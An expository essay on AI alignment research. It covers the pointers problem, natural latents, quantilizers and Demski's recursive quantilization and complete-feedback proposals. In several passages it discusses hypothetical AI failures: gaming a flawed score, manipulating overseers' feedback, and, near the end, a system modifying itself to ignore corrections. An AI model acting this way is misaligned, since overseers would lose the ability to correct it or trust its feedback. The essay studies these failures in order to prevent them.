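Even an honest and careful overseer may misjudge a plan because they misunderstand the world. John Wentworth discusses this in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), which took its name from Demski's series. He begins with an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news of mass graves, but otherwise doesn't notice the genocide. The AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

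The person wants there to be no genocide, whether or not they ever hear of one. Wentworth describes such values as functions of latent variables, quantities that a model infers but never observes directly. For example, the eyes receive light, and the mind infers trees, cars and happy people from it. People care about the true values of these variables rather than their own estimates of them. Someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, and they won't get their wish if an AI merely convinces them of it.

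But a latent variable belongs to a particular model and may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't just want to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help.

Wentworth argues that this problem remains even if people rank the AI's actions directly, as they would for an approval-directed agent. People rank actions by how much value they expect from them, and they base that expectation on their own model of the world. They may lack the time or brainpower to work out an action's consequences, or their model may predict those consequences badly. Their model may also not include the action at all, as premodern people's models did not include genetic engineering. The same problem arises in the nanotechnology example, without any brainwashing.

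An AI that adopts the human's model will make the human's mistakes, but a better model may not contain the things the human values. The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, in the world or in another model corresponds to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "corresponds" means. Wentworth thinks some of these variables do correspond to something. An alien with a very different picture of the world could still notice that examining one tree tells you about other trees.

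An ontological crisis is a similar problem within a single agent. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) proposed that the agent build a map φ from new states to old ones, using information about how actions change the states in each model. The agent would then value a new state *x* at U(φ(x)), where U is the old utility function. That agent has both models, whereas an AI helping a person has to infer the person's model from behavior or from a brain it can't easily read.

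### Translating a concept or tracking it

Demski's 2021 post, also called *The Pointers Problem*, was a reply to Wentworth's. He thought people were confusing several related difficulties, so he separated them:

| Demski's name | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | People can't evaluate options well enough for an AI simply to optimize their evaluations, and it is hard to define what a better evaluation would be. |
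| Compressed pointers | Designers can't write out all human values, so they need a short specification that makes a system learn them properly. |
| Identifiability | Many different sets of values fit the same behavior. Armstrong showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't fix this, and can even favor the exact opposite of a person's values. |
| Ontology mismatch | An AI may not believe in the kinds of things that people value. |
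| Wireheading and manipulation | An AI told to serve human values while still unsure of them may have a reason to change them. |

He sees Goodhart's law behind all of these, meaning the tendency of an approximate measure of value to go wrong once something optimizes it hard. He thinks Wentworth's post is mainly about ontology mismatch, though it also covers part of the problem of amplified values.

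Demski's example of ontology mismatch is depression. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. He imagines an AI that understands all these phenomena but has no single variable for depression, serving people who can think of it only as one condition. Convincing these people that they are cured wouldn't help them. The AI would also do badly if it gave up its better understanding and worked with theirs.

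Wentworth proposes translating between the two models as faithfully as possible and having the AI serve the translated values. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case he would like the AI to fail gracefully rather than act on the least bad one. He also sees no strong reason for the people being helped to want a translation. They want the AI to keep track of what they care about, even if it thinks about it differently.

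Demski therefore proposes that an AI pursue people's values using models that people believe track those values well. In the example, people would have to believe that the AI's estimate of depression reliably rises and falls with the true level. An AI could get people to agree with its estimate by fooling them, so agreement would be the wrong test. People can also believe that someone else tracks the truth better than they do. Demski imagines a psychiatrist with a degree in philosophy, a doctorate in psychology and a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. A person might well trust this psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed they are over their own.

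The proposal lets an AI know more than its overseers without requiring its concepts to match theirs. But it relies on what people believe about the AI, and the AI may be able to influence those beliefs. Demski hopes people could inspect the AI's design for signs that it is trying to fool them. He still lists manipulation as a problem that would remain after the others were solved.

In his harder version of the ghost example, someone's reasons for being honest, working hard and not killing relatives all involve keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy. If they learn that there are no ghosts, they might keep these values, abandon them for simple pleasures, or keep some and drop others. The person doesn't trust their own first reaction, so an AI couldn't decide what to do just by predicting that reaction, even perfectly. It would have to help them think the matter through. One reader doubted that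 many people are like this, since most of what makes someone protect their family doesn't depend on believing in ghosts.

### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove in *Natural Latents* that some concepts will translate into any suitable model. They consider two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who have different models but make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. For example, Alice could be a person who thinks in terms of temperature, and Bob an AI that may not. The two parts could be well-separated regions of gas in a container that has settled to an even temperature.

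Each model must explain everything that the two regions have in common. In other words, once you know the value of the latent variable Λ, learning about one region tells you nothing more about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. Temperature satisfies it, at least approximately. It also has a second property, redundancy, which means that either region is enough to work it out:

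Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A variable with both properties is a natural latent. The main theorem is that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of any variable Bob uses to explain the link between the regions, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The proof starts from the fact that each region alone determines the temperature, so it is part of what they have in common. Bob's variable explains everything they have in common, so it must determine the temperature too. In the other direction, Bob can use the complete state of the first region as his variable, because once that state is known, nothing more can be learned about the second region from the first. Alice's concept is then a function of Bob's variable only if the first region alone determines it. The same argument applies to the second region.

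The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. Unless the coin is almost fair, both batches will give the same majority. Someone who sees only the second batch is uncertain about the first majority by an average of 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the bias is uncertain about that majority by at most about 0.12 bits.

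Natural latents don't always exist. If the phenomena that make up depression act directly on one another, there may be no single quantity that explains their connections and can be inferred from each of them. The happiness of ghosts can't be worked out from any part of the world, so it isn't a natural latent. The theorem doesn't guarantee a translation for either concept. Demski's proposal could still apply to depression, because people could believe that an AI tracks it well even if they can't translate the AI's model into theirs.

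Alice and Bob also have to make the same predictions about the two parts of the world, though they may disagree about everything else. This excludes many cases where people would most want an AI's help, such as that of a premodern person who badly mispredicts the effects of genetic engineering. The theorem also shows only that Bob's model contains enough to determine Alice's concept. Alice and Bob still have to find out which words refer to which variables, and Bob has to learn which of Alice's concepts she cares about.

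## Recursive quantilization, or learning which kinds of search are safe

In the third post of the series, from July 2018, Demski reviews the repairs he made in the first two. Each removes some incentive to cheat but leaves the system with something new to search for. Model-utility learning has to search for a classifier that fits the labels, and it may select the labelling hypothesis. An approval-directed agent has to search for a good model of its overseer. Any of these searches can find something that scores well for the wrong reason, even a hypothesis that is itself an agent with its own aims, which Demski calls a "daemon". Designers can't simply avoid search, because it is more or less the only known way to produce intelligent behavior.

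### Going meta

The third post grew out of a conversation with Lawrence Chan, who described an approach to such problems that he called "going meta", though he was mostly suspicious of it. His example was identifiability, the problem that many sets of values fit the same behavior. To get around it, people could watch others trying to do things, label each case with the values it expresses, and have the system learn from these labels how to infer values. If that goes wrong, people could move up a level and teach the system how to learn from labels, and so on.

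Ordinary research on "learning to learn" tries to make learning faster. Going meta here is meant to let people say, at each new level, which ways of solving the problem below are acceptable. Demski asked what would happen if designers repeated this step forever. Mathematically, he was looking for a fixed point, an arrangement that another repetition would leave unchanged. He thought the idea "fairly hopeless" but wanted to see how it would go. To try it, he needed a kind of search that stays fairly safe when its objective is slightly wrong.

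### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, proposed such a search in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, called the safe distribution. This could be how likely a person is to take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by a utility function and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*. If *q* is 1, it imitates the person. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions the person might conceivably take.

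The picking is random for a reason. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers agents that choose the single action with the best mix of high utility and resemblance to human behavior. Their losses have no limit, because all the harm that the utility function overlooks may lie in that one action. A quantilizer spreads its choice out. If the safe distribution gives action *a* the probability D(a), the quantilizer gives it

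Q(a) = D(a) / q if *a* is in the top fraction, and 0 otherwise.

(An action on the boundary gets whatever probability remains, which is never more than D(a)/q.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Adding up the catastrophic actions, whose total probability under the safe distribution is *c*, gives

P(catastrophe) = Σ Q(a) ≤ Σ D(a) / q = c / q

Suppose an action drawn from the safe distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing catastrophe, and *q* is 1%. The quantilizer's risk is then at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in 10,000. It gets that high only if every catastrophic action ranks in the top 1%, for example because the utility function overrates them all. If one of them had the highest score, a maximizer would choose it every time.

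The same reasoning limits ordinary costs. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, the expected cost of sampling from the top 10% is at most ten times that of following the safe distribution. *New paper* also answers an old objection that an agent that settles for a good enough result might build a maximizer to do its work. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people would hardly ever do it.

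Taylor found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Carey found that the guarantee on overall performance also requires a limit on how much good the utility function can leave unmeasured. Suppose half of a person's actions do 100 units of unmeasured good and half do 100 units of unmeasured harm. The person does no net harm on average, but if the utility function ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with *q* at 50% does 100 units of harm every time.

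Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, the agent had to drive a car to a finish line but received a score for how far right it was, so an ordinary reinforcement learner parked on the right-hand hill. Quantilizers beat the ordinary learner by the true measure in all three tasks. A quantilizer trained on the top 1% of demonstrations did much better than plain imitation at making a simulated robot hop forward, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and at pinball. Pinball was the only task that satisfied the conditions of the guarantee.

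Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, doubts that the method gains much over a model that imitates people, because a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. The bound reflects the same trade-off, since making *q* ten times smaller strengthens selection but also multiplies the permitted risk by ten. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

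### Learning the safe distribution

All this assumes that someone can supply a safe distribution. Demski's third post is about what to do when people believe one exists but don't know what it is.

The system has to learn it from human feedback, so it searches through candidate distributions for one that fits what people have told it. That search can exploit mistakes in the feedback, so the system quantilizes it as well. But quantilizing it requires a safe distribution over candidate distributions, which nobody knows either, so the system has to learn that too, and the same problem comes up again one level higher. Demski lists the first few levels, and the bridge from his second post can illustrate them:

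| Level | What the system looks for | In the bridge example |
|---|---|---|
| Object level | Plans that achieve high utility | A plan for a bridge |
| Meta 1 | Distributions containing only plans that the utility function evaluates correctly | The sorts of plans civil engineers draw up, with no plans to fool a camera |
| Meta 2 | Distributions containing only distributions that the learner at Meta 1 can evaluate correctly | Various collections of plans, none of them built to hide a few camera tricks from the learner |

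Learning each level separately would never end, so Demski has the system learn a single safe distribution for all of them. This distribution would capture something like the human idea of a "non-fishy" way of doing things. If it is fishy to choose a plan because it misleads the person judging it, it is also fishy to choose a distribution of plans for that reason.

At the start, the system has very broad ideas about what might be safe, so it barely optimizes. It follows a human-written default strategy of asking people questions. As it learns, it steers towards the questions that would settle the most important ambiguities.

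Demski's main worry was whether people could judge these distributions. To judge a distribution over plans, a person would need to look at both typical and unusual plans and be sure the sample was representative. They would also have to read the code that generates the plans and check that it isn't intelligently pursuing some aim of its own. Judging a distribution over distributions would be even harder. He thought people would need a massive advance in tools for understanding AI systems before they could give useful feedback at the higher levels.

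### Feedback on the process

Two years later, Demski gave a broader reason for wanting to learn at every level. His *Learning Normativity* (2020) starts from the claim that no kind of feedback is wholly reliable, and that nobody can write down a function at any level that they would be happy to see maximized. People still learn under these conditions. For example, children learn correct English from speakers who make mistakes and from rules that have exceptions, and some end up writing better than their teachers.

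Much of the post concerns process-level feedback, which covers both a system's answer and how the system reached it. A person who could inspect the system's reasoning could, for example, object to the labelling hypothesis, which labels alone can't rule out. The feedback must also reach the whole process, because if one component receives all the criticism and corrects the rest of the system, nobody can correct that component.

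The system also needs to generalize from what people tell it, and deleting bad hypotheses doesn't achieve this. Suppose a system gives probability 0.5 to a harmless hypothesis and 0.25 to each of two nearly identical harmful ones. If a person deletes one of the harmful ones, the remaining probabilities have to add up to 1 again, so the other harmful one rises from 0.25 to 0.33. Demski wants the system to lower the probability of the second harmful hypothesis instead, because it resembles the first.

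His first formal version uses programs that each contain an answer to the user's problem, a value function, a safe distribution and a setting for how hard to optimize. The quantilizer draws three programs, takes the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and the setting from the third, and uses them to select a new program. It repeats this until the mix of programs stops changing. Demski found two faults in this scheme. First, the system permanently fixes the meaning of each piece of feedback when it receives it, so it can't reinterpret old feedback as it learns more about what people mean. Second, harmful programs in the starting mix could select successors that look innocent but have subtle flaws, and then disappear from the mix. Feedback on the final mix would never apply to the harmful programs, and feedback on the starting mix wouldn't generalize.

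### Question-answering systems

*Recursive Quantilizers II*, which Demski published in December 2020, tries to fix both problems. The programs are now question-answering systems. Anyone can ask such a system the question they care about, and also "what is a safe distribution over question-answering systems?" and "how should we score them?"

People supply the first safe distribution and the first scoring function, and the quantilizer uses these to produce a distribution over systems. In the next round it draws two systems from this distribution, uses one to generate a scoring function and the other to generate a safe distribution, and quantilizes again. This continues until another round would change nothing. No system scores itself, because the system that supplies the scoring function is drawn independently. The feedback includes many examples of people answering questions, and of people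 marking what looks wrong as they read a system's code or watch it run.

Demski wants people always to be able to correct the system, so it must not ignore them. This seems to conflict with his other demand, that the system be free to reinterpret what people say, since they sometimes say things they don't mean. *Learning Normativity* suggests that a system might discover that a person's feedback is worse just before lunch. Under the new scheme, the first scoring function would take pre-lunch ratings at face value, and systems selected in later rounds could learn to discount them. But a system that disregarded human feedback altogether should fail in the first round, which takes all feedback literally. People could also mark down any system that fails to penalize other systems for ignoring people altogether.

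This works cleanly only if all the feedback is available from the start. In practice, people would add feedback as they watched the system and noticed problems, and by then a half-trained system might confidently treat the new feedback as mistaken. Ideally, Demski would restart training each time feedback is added, but he admits this is intractable, so a practical version could only approximate it.

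The scheme borrows its structure from Christiano's iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of an AI system, the system learns to imitate the person with helpers, and the cycle repeats. Demski's version also trains a faster model to approximate the result of each round before starting the next. In Christiano's scheme, though, a person decides at every stage how to use the help. That may make it safer, but it limits the system to how well people can break problems into parts. Demski wants people to be able to point out flaws in human reasoning and have the system reason differently. He argues that if some useful kind of reasoning were still off limits, it would be because no reasoning that people approve of could approve of it, and no reliably safe method could use it.

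### Why the guarantee breaks down

By the end of the same post, Demski suspected that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. The c/q bound covers one round of selection. If the output of each round supplies the safe distribution for the next, the bound becomes c/qⁿ after *n* rounds. With *c* at one in a million and *q* at 1%, the bound is one in 10,000 after the first round, one in 100 after the second, and 1 after the third. A bound of 1 provides no guarantee of safety, though it doesn't mean that catastrophe is certain.

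Demski suggested that each round might produce systems that are better at recognizing catastrophes, so that the added risk shrinks quickly. If the added risk started at one in 10,000 and halved every round, the total risk would never exceed one in 5,000, even over infinitely many rounds. He did not know how to show that the improvement would be fast enough.

His next objection is that random errors can spread. Because a quantilizer chooses at random, it will sometimes pick a system with a poor scoring function. That system may then help select others, which choose the scoring functions and safe distributions for later rounds. The procedure corrects these errors only if it starts close enough to good values for each round to improve on the last. Otherwise, it may settle into some other set of values that is just as consistent and stable.

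There may be many such sets. Suppose that one random system in a billion is good enough to start from, while one in a million coherently pursues something people would hate. To find a good one, *q* has to be around one in a billion. Since *c* is one in a million, *c*/*q* is 1,000, and the guarantee is worthless even in the first round. To avoid this, people would have to supply a safe distribution in which good systems are already much more common than dangerous ones, so they would have to solve most of the problem before quantilization began.

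In a comment under the post, Demski suggested sampling small variations on the current system. The quantilizer would then only have to improve a system that was already good, and catastrophic changes would only have to be rare among those variations. But it is hard to define a small variation, because a system might give almost the same answers as before yet recommend a scoring function that would favor reversing the system's values a round later. Designers could also compare the answers of the systems it selects, and of the systems those select, but each further check makes sampling harder.

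He also suggested that a new system should have to improve on its predecessor in several ways at once, perhaps including halving the risk of catastrophe, and that the process should stop when it can't find a system that does. The existing systems would estimate that risk, so one bad estimate could cause a catastrophe.

### Does a system need to learn at every level?

Rohin Shah, who reviewed the 2020 posts for the Alignment Newsletter, raised a doubt close to one Demski had expressed in 2018. People thinking abstractly often miss things they would notice at once in a concrete case, so their feedback at high levels may be poor. Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier, but replied that the system only has to be able to use feedback at any level and doesn't need to receive it at every level. A single compact program has to answer questions at every level, so correcting it at one level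 should change how it reasons at others. If people can't think past the fifth level because they run out of working memory, the system should work out what they would say if they had more.

Shah also doubted that learning at all levels was necessary. Researchers often interpret feedback by assuming that people usually choose the better option and sometimes slip, and this crude assumption has worked well. Demski expected it to fail in very capable systems because it implies that people most value whatever they do most often, which is false wherever mistakes are more common than correct choices. Shah accepted the point about extreme capability but said that a crude training method can still produce a system with a subtler understanding than the method contains.

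Their deeper disagreement was over whether a method has to work at every level of capability. Shah preferred methods whose failures people can notice and fix, such as a system that acts only in situations on an approved list, which grows over time, and otherwise falls back on something safe. Developers could inspect and test a system somewhat more capable than people, then use it to design its successor. Demski answered that they might misjudge how capable it was. GPT-3, a language model that could imitate many kinds of writers, clearly had more knowledge than any one imitation showed. A system slightly smarter than any human and with slightly wrong values might, for example, steer alignment research. Shah thought careful testing would have caught any flaw likely to matter much.

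If Shah is right that people can repair each generation before building the next, they don't need a system that learns at every level from the start. Demski conceded that his scheme might need other solutions to get going, and that those might be enough by themselves.

### Complete feedback

In 2024 Demski proposed a simpler condition, "complete feedback", which requires that a trainer be able to give feedback on any part of a system's thinking, including its hypotheses. It keeps the process-level feedback of the earlier schemes but drops the quantilizers. He describes it in terms of logical induction, which assigns probabilities through an imaginary market where simple programs, called traders, bet on whether statements are true. Feedback is complete if the trainer can add any trader to the market, including one that cancels out another trader's bets.

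In reinforcement learning, by contrast, feedback is limited to rewards and observations, and no reward can be evidence against the hypothesis that whatever the user will reward is good. With complete feedback, the trainer can reject that hypothesis directly. The system accepts all the feedback it has already received, but the trainer should teach it to distrust feedback it would get by manipulating people. Demski calls feedback the system can trust "legitimate".

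Demski presents this as, in some sense, a necessary condition for safety but not a sufficient one. A hypothesis that starts with enough influence could still manipulate the trainer into strengthening it, and the trainer would have to notice this. One reader suggested that a system that learns only from whether things are true or false deals purely in beliefs. Demski answered that such training can't rule out hypotheses with aims of their own, because a system can learn to use its predictions as actions. The reader then objected that editing a system's beliefs in a way that makes its predictions worse works against the system's learning process, which may find a way around the edit.

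Demski left open whether a system can avoid two bad incentives at once. If it counts manipulated feedback as legitimate, it has a reason to manipulate people. But a system that learns to distrust such feedback may have a reason to modify itself to ignore corrections it considers corrupt, including sound ones.
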